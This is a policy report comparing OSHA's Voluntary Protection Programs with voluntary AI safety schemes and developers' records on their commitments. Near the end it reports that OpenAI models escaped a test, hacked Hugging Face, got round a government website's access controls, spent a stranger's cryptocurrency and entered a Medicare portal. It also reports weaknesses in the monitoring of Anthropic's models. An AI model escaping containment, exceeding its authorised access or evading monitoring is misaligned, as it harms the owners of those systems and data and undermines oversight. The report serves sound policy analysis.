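Some members stayed in the programme when their own figures showed they no longer met its terms. In 2007, 12% of members had at least one three-year injury rate above their industry's average. One reported a rate of 10.0 in an industry that averaged 2.4. Another had been above average for five consecutive years and still held Star status, the programme's highest level.

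The second audit found high rates at 157 of the 1,834 members, or 9%. Of these, 108 had high rates over three years and 49 over two. OSHA's policy was to wait until a site's three-year average exceeded the industry's. A small site could drop its worst year from the average, so this could take four years. It then had two more years to bring the rate down, so it could stay in the programme with a high rate for up to six years.

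OSHA mostly followed this policy. It put 75 of the 108 sites on two-year plans, and five others withdrew. For the remaining 28, OSHA either had no record of acting or admitted that it had not required a plan. In 22 of those cases, its national and regional offices disagreed about the site's injury rate.

The auditors added these 157 sites to 79 that OSHA had cited for serious, wilful or repeat violations. They concluded that 236 members, or 13%, "did not fully protect their employees". David Michaels, then head of OSHA, called this misleading, saying that injury rates vary a lot from year to year, especially at small sites, and give "only a partial impression" of how well a site protects its workers.

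He was right that a high rate can be bad luck. A plant with 100 workers and a true rate of 1.25, half its industry's average of 2.5, still has about a 4% chance of averaging more than 2.5 over three years. Some of the 108 sites were probably just unlucky, and expelling them would not have made anyone safer.

But OSHA used the same rates as proof that the programme worked. Bad luck is a good reason not to expel a site after one bad year, but it doesn't justify waiting three years to act. OSHA could visit the site that year to find out whether it had been unlucky or had stopped maintaining its machines.

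### Deaths, serious violations and known faults

GAO identified 30 member sites where a total of 32 people had died between January 2003 and August 2008. Its concern was how OSHA responded to these deaths. The deaths alone don't show that member sites were unusually dangerous, since the programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, counting state-run versions.

Seventeen of the 30 sites stayed in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatalities. Five sites withdrew, and OSHA gave five others a year's conditional status. It had not yet reviewed the remaining three because its inspectors were still investigating. One site kept its Star status after a death that led OSHA to cite it for ten violations. Seven were serious, and another concerned discrepancies in its injury logs.

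The programme's files contained no record of how regional staff had responded to any of the deaths, so OSHA's national office couldn't tell whether the staff had reviewed each site's safety system, as required.

The 79 members with citations in the second audit had received them between October 2008 and September 2012, after deaths, severe injuries, complaints or referrals. By April 2013, 55 of them were still members with no change in status, while 22 had left or were about to. OSHA had made follow-up visits to only about a third of the 79. It also had not investigated why its own reviews failed to catch the problems in time, so it missed a chance to improve those reviews.

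OSHA told the auditors that it had already dealt with the inconsistent follow-up. Under a policy it issued in May 2013, a site would lose its active status within ten days when a death or catastrophe led to an inspection. The 2026 manual allows 30 days.

Chemical plants can also remain members while they fix known faults. If reviewers find that a plant's pressure-relief system falls short of good engineering practice, the plant normally has two years to correct it, and in some cases four. It can regain full Star status after the first year if OSHA accepts its engineering study and repair plan. In the meantime, it must protect workers and deal with the most dangerous faults first. This arrangement is reasonable because redesigning such a system takes time and expulsion wouldn't speed it up. But people living near the plant could see its Star flag without knowing that it still had repairs to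 make.

### Why OSHA rarely expels members

When GAO reported, OSHA had terminated none of the 30 sites where workers had died, though five had withdrawn. The number of terminations understates how many sites OSHA removes, because OSHA first asks a failing site to withdraw and starts termination only if the site refuses. EPA likewise asked Performance Track plants with poor management systems to withdraw. But a site may also withdraw because it changed owners or lost interest, so the number of withdrawals doesn't show how many sites OSHA removed.

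The current rules give a failing site good reason to withdraw before it is terminated. A terminated site must wait three years to reapply, but one that withdraws to avoid termination can reapply a year after OSHA closes its enforcement case. A site can appeal termination to the head of OSHA, and if it loses, the regional office may still let it withdraw instead.

This saves OSHA the work of a formal dispute but hides the failure. When a site withdraws, OSHA removes its application and review reports from the public file. The site must stop using the programme's flag but can keep displaying its plaque. Losing membership is therefore a weak deterrent for a firm that joined mainly for its reputation.

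Embarrassment may be another reason for OSHA's reluctance. Expelling a site means admitting that a workplace OSHA called exemplary was not, and after a death, people may ask why the site was exempt from routine inspections. Neither audit tried to measure this effect, so its importance is unknown.

The rules also make it easier to keep a member than to remove one. A regional administrator can renew a site's Star status, but only the head of OSHA can terminate it. OSHA also requires regional administrators to promote the programme and meet its goals, even though they are the officials who would recommend a removal.

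Between 2003 and 2008, those goals included growth targets that helped double the membership. OSHA's national office asked for between 125 and 285 new federal members a year, and the regions together fell short every year. OSHA also admitted seven of its own local offices. The targets rewarded staff for recruiting new members, and GAO described no equivalent target for checking existing ones.

Staff shortages made both tasks harder. Several regional administrators told GAO that they would struggle to expand the programme further with their existing resources. From 2000 to 2006, OSHA saved time by giving almost 10% of sites shortened reviews, which covered only one or two of the four parts of a management system. It later dropped these reviews because the parts were too closely connected to assess separately.

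In fiscal 2012, at least 127 members were six months or more overdue for a review. Visiting 1,834 members once every five years would take about 370 reviews a year. OSHA said it reapproved more than 250 sites in fiscal 2013, when budget cuts limited travel for half the year. The AFL-CIO has since told Congress that severe cuts to OSHA's resources have greatly reduced the agency's ability to protect workers. A site that OSHA doesn't visit may remain a member because nobody has found a reason to remove it.

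### The 2025 and 2026 changes

In August 2025, OSHA announced plans to add a membership level called Elite and to make wider use of the trained volunteers who help with reviews. Its new manual took effect on 16 June 2026. The manual replaced a January 2020 directive and increased the number of required parts of a management system from four to seven, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*. EHS Today's *OSHA Realigns VPP Core Elements* (2026) reported that the members' association called the new requirements "another step forward".

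Elite is open to sites that have belonged to the programme for at least 15 years. OSHA visits them every seven to eight years instead of every three to five. In return, they must meet stricter conditions. For the previous five years, an Elite site must have had:

- injury rates below its industry's average in every year
- no work-related employee deaths, and no incident that put three or more employees in hospital
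- no upheld serious, wilful or repeat violations
- no period on conditional status or on a plan to reduce its injury rate.

The site must also provide at least one volunteer reviewer and answer extra questions in its yearly self-evaluation. A site that stops meeting any one of the conditions returns to ordinary Star status within 30 days and must meet them all for another five years before it can qualify again. OSHA may be more willing to return a site to Star status than to expel it, because the step is milder.

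Elite would save OSHA some work. If 100 sites went from a review every five years to one every eight, OSHA would do 7.5 fewer reviews a year. That would save 90 to 150 staff-days if each review took as long as a first review. But it would mean fewer outside checks on injury figures that both audits found unreliable.

The yearly rate condition also favours large sites and sites that hide injuries. The plant with 100 workers and a true rate half its industry's average has about a 13% chance of exceeding that average in any one year, and about a 50% chance of exceeding it at least once in five years. Many safe small plants would therefore fail to qualify, and managers close to qualifying would have more reason to discourage injury reports.

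A second new status, Emeritus, is for sites with at least 25 years at Star level. They leave the programme, return to the routine inspection list and stop submitting self-evaluations, but receive a letter of commendation and can buy a plaque. This lets OSHA honour a site's past record without exempting it from routine inspections or spending staff time on reviews. But few sites may want it, because they would lose their inspection exemption.

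The manual answers some of the auditors' criticisms better than others:

| Problem the auditors found | What the 2026 manual provides |
|---|---|
| OSHA had not measured the programme's effect | A yearly review of members' injury statistics |
| Sites could stay for up to six years with high injury rates | Still a three-year average, followed by a two-year plan |
| Regional staff responded inconsistently to deaths | Suspension, then a notice of termination if OSHA issues a citation, unless the region decides against it |
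| Reviews were overdue | Longer gaps between visits for Elite sites, and extensions that regional administrators can grant |
| Reviewers often lacked access to medical records | A request for access about two weeks before the visit, when staff need the records |

OSHA's response to deaths is the clearest improvement on the practice GAO described. When OSHA issues a citation after a work-related death, the regional office must now meet the site's managers and either begin removal or tell the national office that it sees no need to. The manual also makes termination automatic if OSHA finds, in a final decision, that a site retaliated against a whistleblower, or if government lawyers sue the site over such a case. That may make workers less afraid to report injuries, and so make the injury figures more reliable.

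OSHA still has no plan to measure whether the programme prevents injuries. It will evaluate Elite after five years, but the only test it specifies is whether enough sites accept and keep the status. It could learn more by offering the longer interval between reviews to a randomly chosen half of the eligible sites. Reviewers could then visit both halves in the same year and compare the hazards they find.

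Some members of Congress want to write the programme into law, which would make it harder for a future head of OSHA to close it the way EPA's head closed Performance Track. But the law would address the auditors' main criticisms only if it also required OSHA to measure the programme's effect and to act sooner when a member's injury rate rises.

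## What AI developers are now offered for voluntary safety work

OSHA can reward a factory with fewer inspections because it would otherwise inspect the factory. Governments rarely inspect AI developers, so most of their offers concern fines or lawsuits instead. The four main offers had become law or official policy by December 2026, though California's doesn't have to open until 2028.

| Offer | What the developer must do | What it gets | Who checks | How it loses the benefit |
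|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Sign the code and follow it | A recognised way to show compliance, lighter monitoring and possibly lower fines | The European Commission's AI Office | By leaving the code or failing to follow it |
| Texas defence | Find its own violation, for example by testing its system | No liability under the state's AI law | The attorney general and the courts, after a violation | By failing to show that it met the terms |
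| California's SB 813 | Hire an auditor | A court can take the audit into account | A private auditor | A court can give the audit little weight |
| US testing framework | Give the government early access to its model | An official assessment, if officials share it, and goodwill | The National Security Agency | It has no enforceable benefit to lose |

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe to document those models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test the models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

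Those duties are compulsory, but the Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs mainly accepts the code's interpretation of the law, so the EU is rewarding firms more for complying in a particular way than for going beyond the law.

Until official technical standards are ready, a developer may rely on the code to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. A developer that does not follow the code has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code offers less protection than the standards will, because meeting a standard creates a legal presumption that the firm has met the duties the standard covers, and following the code does not.

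Signing also brings something close to inspection relief. In its 2025 guidelines for developers, the Commission committed to focusing on whether signatories follow the code. It warned that developers that don't sign may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because it will know less about how they comply.

The penalty relief is vaguer. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify a discount. So, unlike a firm that uses EPA's Audit Policy, a signatory can't work out in advance how much signing would reduce a fine.

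The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It promised that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines for only four months, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into line, so it is too early to tell whether signatories pay less in fines than other developers. For now, the value of signing depends on what the Commission has promised.

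Knowing who signed the code probably doesn't help the Commission much in deciding which companies to watch. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Because nearly every large Western developer has signed, signing can't distinguish careful developers from careless ones, just as Red Tractor membership can't distinguish clean dairy farms from polluting ones. Meta's refusal is also weak evidence of carelessness, since the company objected to the code on legal grounds.

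The safety chapter requires signatories to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control. They must normally involve outside evaluators, and they must send the AI Office a report on each model. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories could get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking the code.

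### Framework defences in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The fine for a violation the company can't fix is $80,000 to $200,000.

A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to substantially comply with a risk framework, which can be the generative AI profile published by NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised framework.

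This is closest to penalty relief, but the terms are looser than EPA's. As worded, the Texas defence doesn't require the company to report or correct the violation, so a company could apparently find a violation, tell nobody, and still have a defence if the state sued later. A separate clause lets any company avoid a lawsuit by correcting a violation within 60 days of a notice from the attorney general.

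The framework route also rewards companies for following procedures, without testing the results. NIST's framework advises organisations to identify, measure and manage their risks, but it has no pass mark, so a company could follow it faithfully and still release a system that had done badly in the company's own tests. NIST doesn't certify anyone either, so the first outside check of the company's work might come in court.

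The defence is probably worth little to most frontier developers. Most of the Texas bans apply only to a company that intended the harm, and a company that searches its systems for harmful behaviour is unlikely to have intended it. The defence also covers only cases the attorney general brings under this act, so it does not protect a company from injury claims under ordinary law.

Colorado's version was stricter. Its 2024 law dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company would have had a defence only if it found and corrected the violation and also followed NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent. The law never took effect. The legislature postponed it until June 2026, and on 14 May the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut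 Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). The new version dropped the framework defence.

Any company that had adopted a framework to qualify lost the legal benefit before it could claim it. Companies elsewhere will factor in the risk of a similar repeal when deciding how much to spend on qualifying.

### How California's safe harbour shrank

An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by government, that would certify AI developers or systems against safety goals. The nonprofit Fathom is the idea's main promoter. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state choose the safety outcomes it wants and licensed verifiers work out how to test for them. Companies would volunteer for testing and earn a seal of approval if they passed. A state could add protection from lawsuits to attract more companies. An AI model would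 lose its certificate if it stopped meeting the standard, and verifiers would have to stay independent of the industry to keep their licences.

California's Senate Bill 813, sponsored by Fathom, originally offered a full safe harbour, which the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". If a certified AI system injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have defeated a claim by proving that it held a certificate at the time, even if the claimant had shown that the developer was careless. This affirmative defence would not have covered harm that the developer caused intentionally.

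The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom then planned a new version with a different kind of legal protection, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The texts collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how the benefit changed:

| Version | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Give the developer an affirmative defence |
| Later in 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut |
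| January 2026 | Nothing |
| Signed on 9 September 2026 | Count as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The presumption was a much smaller benefit than the defence. In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care changes less than it seems to. The final clause may change even less, because American courts generally let a company show that it followed the accepted practice of its industry. The clause also refers only to whether an audit was performed, not to whether the system passed. If the auditor found serious faults, the injured person's lawyer might want to show the jury the report.

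Suppose people bring claims worth $100 million a year against a developer and normally win half. The affirmative defence would save the developer nearly $50 million, at the expense of the people it had harmed. If the presumption cut the claimants' share from 50% to 45%, it would save the developer $5 million. If the final clause cuts it to 49%, the saving is $1 million. A $2 million audit would therefore pay for itself under either of the first two versions, but not under the law as signed.

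The law lets auditors qualify as verification organisations, but nobody has to hire one. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can gain and lose that status. The agency must consider their expertise, cybersecurity and independence from the companies they assess. Verification organisations must report every year on their methods and funding.

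A developer may pay its own verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that hopes to be hired again still has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had.

The legislature also moved the bill away from testing whether AI systems achieve safety results. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the June 2026 version would have set up a seven-member commission to write two levels of standards. The higher level was for systems that did substantially more than the law required and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no higher level. It defines an audit as an assessment of the internal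 controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

An audit under SB 813 could therefore check only procedures. Verifiers must show that they can assess the risks an AI system poses, so some may choose to test models as well, but the law doesn't require testing for a court to use the audit. The law also gives developers no particular reason to go beyond compliance, which the higher standard was meant to encourage.

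Weakening the reward probably helped the bill pass. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, reported final votes of 37–0 in the Senate and 53–4 in the Assembly. Legislators also passed a companion bill to create a register of AI auditors.

### Verification bills in other states

Fathom's idea reached at least four state legislatures in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *California nonprofit pushes voluntary AI safety certification legislation*. Two states had acted by June. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Virginia ordered a formal study in April and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May. Virginia's study offers developers nothing yet.

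Connecticut's pilot is part of Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law that the governor signed on 29 May 2026 (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026). The state's consumer protection department will run the pilot and may approve up to five verification bodies (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Their job is to help ensure that companies comply with state laws on AI and data privacy. The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the auditing firm BABL AI (2026).

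Fathom describes the benefit to companies as "a trusted market signal", so the scheme mainly offers recognition. That could matter to a firm selling AI to hospitals or schools, which may be unable to test it themselves. It would matter less to a frontier developer whose products people already know and use.

The law also requires a public policy institute to evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. This is a better start than OSHA made with its Voluntary Protection Programs, which ran for decades without a reliable evaluation. But a pilot with at most five verifiers may attract too few companies to show whether verification reduces harm. The evaluators could more easily learn whether verifiers agree with each other, if the department asks two of them to examine the same product.

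Fathom, the main supporter of these schemes, argues that verification should be compulsory where an AI system could cause a catastrophe and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Most of the risks that set frontier developers apart are potentially catastrophic, so Fathom would not rely on voluntary verification for them.

### Pre-release testing by the US government

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before companies deploy them.

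The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of how well the model can carry out cyberattacks.
2. If it does count, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before offering the model to other trusted partners.
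3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The order offers no explicit reward for any of this. It gives developers of tested models no protection in court and no relief from other rules. Choosing partners jointly is, if anything, a concession by the developer, which could otherwise choose them alone. The order also states, as executive orders routinely do, that it creates no benefit anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that expected favourable treatment in return could not insist on it.

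Developers may still gain in less formal ways. Officials can share their assessments, which might reveal a dangerous ability that the company's own tests missed. Taking part may also keep a developer on good terms with the government. Lawyers writing in Mondaq argue that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. If they are right, the reward for taking part is avoiding a penalty that no law defines, and developers can only guess how severe it would be.

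The framework rewards developers for providing access, whatever the results. The order doesn't authorise the government to require a licence or clearance, so a developer could take part, learn that its model is very good at hacking, and release it anyway. The tests cover only cyberattacks, and a developer gets no credit under the order for work to reduce the risk from biological weapons or to keep a model under human control.

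Secrecy further limits the value of taking part. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds are classified and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer can announce that it took part, but customers can't find out what the testers looked for, and outside researchers can't judge whether the scheme makes models safer.

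At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, independent audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

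The companies got public praise from the president. They may also have hoped to put off legislation, but the threat from Congress was weak when they signed. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and Duball reports that the Speaker of the House called consensus on it "elusive". The companies' main reason to keep the promise may therefore be pressure from the states, the courts and the public.

### Federal bills

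The leading proposals in Congress rely more on duties than on rewards. In June 2026 Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office invited comments before the formal introduction of a bill (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would adopt Fathom's verification organisations but make their use mandatory for some developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed verifier. They would face civil penalties and court orders if they broke the rules, as *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office explains.

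Sources differ on what the verifiers would do. Fathom compares the job to crash-testing a car, with verifiers examining the models themselves. Cybersecurity Dive describes an audit of whether companies meet the draft's transparency requirements. In the California committee's summary, verifiers would check compliance and also judge whether a developer's safety plans and precautions were adequate. The difference matters because a developer could publish everything the law requires and still have a dangerous model.

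In May, Illinois's legislature also passed a bill requiring large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. If such laws spread, a separate reward for having an audit would go to developers for something they already had to do.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December 2026, but none had become law. They were Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. As Transformer describes them, none offers a safe harbour or lower penalties for extra safety work. The SAFE AI Act would increase developers' liability by making them responsible for unintended harm their models cause to third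 parties. That would give every developer a reason to take more care, whether or not it joined a voluntary scheme.

The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026, comes closer to offering relief. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it would have required the government to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court before blocking a model, allowed evaluators to work without a licence, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Freedom from state rules could be valuable to a developer. But a federal law that overrides them normally does so for the whole industry, so a developer that did only the minimum would get the same relief as one that did much more.

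## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

AI developers made safety promises to governments before any law rewarded them for doing so. They did so mainly for their reputations, and hardly anyone checked whether they kept their promises. A reward scheme would involve many of the same companies and similar promises, so their record is the closest evidence of how they would respond to one.

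### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find dangerous faults, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether any of the companies kept their commitments.

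Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed, by the end of 2024, that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%.

| Company | Share of the 30 points |
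|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped them keep their commitments, but companies that already took such commitments seriously may also have been more likely to join.

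Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's main text gives 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and others may have had good reason to keep their security secret. The average was also low, at 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Those zeros are stronger evidence that companies did not act, because such rewards work only if people know about them, so a company that offered them would have little reason to hide it.

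The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them. But half the companies got full marks automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government.

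These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and a company could get full marks for publishing a good policy that it ignored. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The commitments were also worded so vaguely that the two researchers scoring each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

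The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models could do, for instance, but probably would have done so anyway to sell them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also measures disclosure, and its average score shows no steady improvement. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Changes in the companies and questions the index includes may explain part of this swing. Some companies did improve over the period, such as AI21 Labs, which rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

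Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked closely with the index's researchers scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into being scored. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one. If so, large developers may respond to recognition by doing only about as much as their rivals.

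### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risks below them. The companies were to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

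Four more companies joined later. Only 12 of the 20 have published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The total was still 12 in September 2026, when *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how the frameworks had changed.

Zhu traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of about 300 significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half if the 173 commitments that the developers added are also counted as changes. Zhu also counted a change as weakening a commitment if it made the commitment stricter in one way and looser in another.

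Developers often failed to mention what they had changed. They published explanations for eight of the revisions, but these left out 30% of the changes and gave only the general area of another 34%. The explanations failed to clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version of its framework made outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the 12 items in its list of changes mentioned this.

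AI models did much of the sorting in this study, and no second person independently checked Zhu's decisions. The models often gave different answers on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only partly, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu doesn't conclude that companies hid changes on purpose. The people who write the explanations may just be more eager to describe what they added.

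### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This was a much more demanding promise than publishing a report, because a pause could have cost the company a great deal.

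Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This reasoning has some merit. If one company stops while the others carry on, it bears all the losses from stopping and may barely reduce the danger, which is another case of free-riding. But competition was also the most predictable pressure on the promise. Outsiders who had relied on the promise learned that Anthropic would keep it only while the company considered the losses acceptable.

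Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the promise to stop with recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. These should tell outsiders more about the company's risks, but they constrain the company less than a promise to stop, because it can report a serious risk and carry on.

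Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that Anthropic changed the policy without consulting safety researchers, governments or the people it affected. In the company's favour, it announced the change openly and explained it at length.

However, the explanation was incomplete. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in version 3.0, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved an existing commitment and 26 were additions. Anthropic's explanation omitted 27 of the 86, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for most of its revisions, including the three that followed by the end of May, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision.

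A company that drops a promise to pause may still slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training in 2026 to improve safety, after a series of incidents with their models. But the companies chose when to slow down and for how long, so a regulator could not have counted on it.

### What METR found

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave METR a chance to check what the company said about itself. In the report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

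METR's reviewers broadly agreed with the new rating but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

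The risk may stay low as the models improve if good safeguards are keeping it low. But if it is low because the models are limited, it will probably rise as those limits disappear, unless the safeguards get better.

The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the published report. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

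The review was still a limited check. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

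This time the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Outside review can also improve a company's own reporting. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic could have blocked this criticism and deserves some credit for allowing it. In its August report, Anthropic also admitted failures that outsiders would have struggled to find, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted AI agents with access to sensitive resources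 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### Reporting their own failures

OpenAI's recent disclosures are an example of voluntary reporting by an AI developer. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. The models were OpenAI's, whose staff had not realised that the models had broken out of their test until Hugging Face told them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

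OpenAI then set up a public page for such incidents. By 16 October it listed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI took months to notice or disclose them. In one, a model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

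The best-known delay was in reporting an incident in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September, according to dates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach (Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026)).

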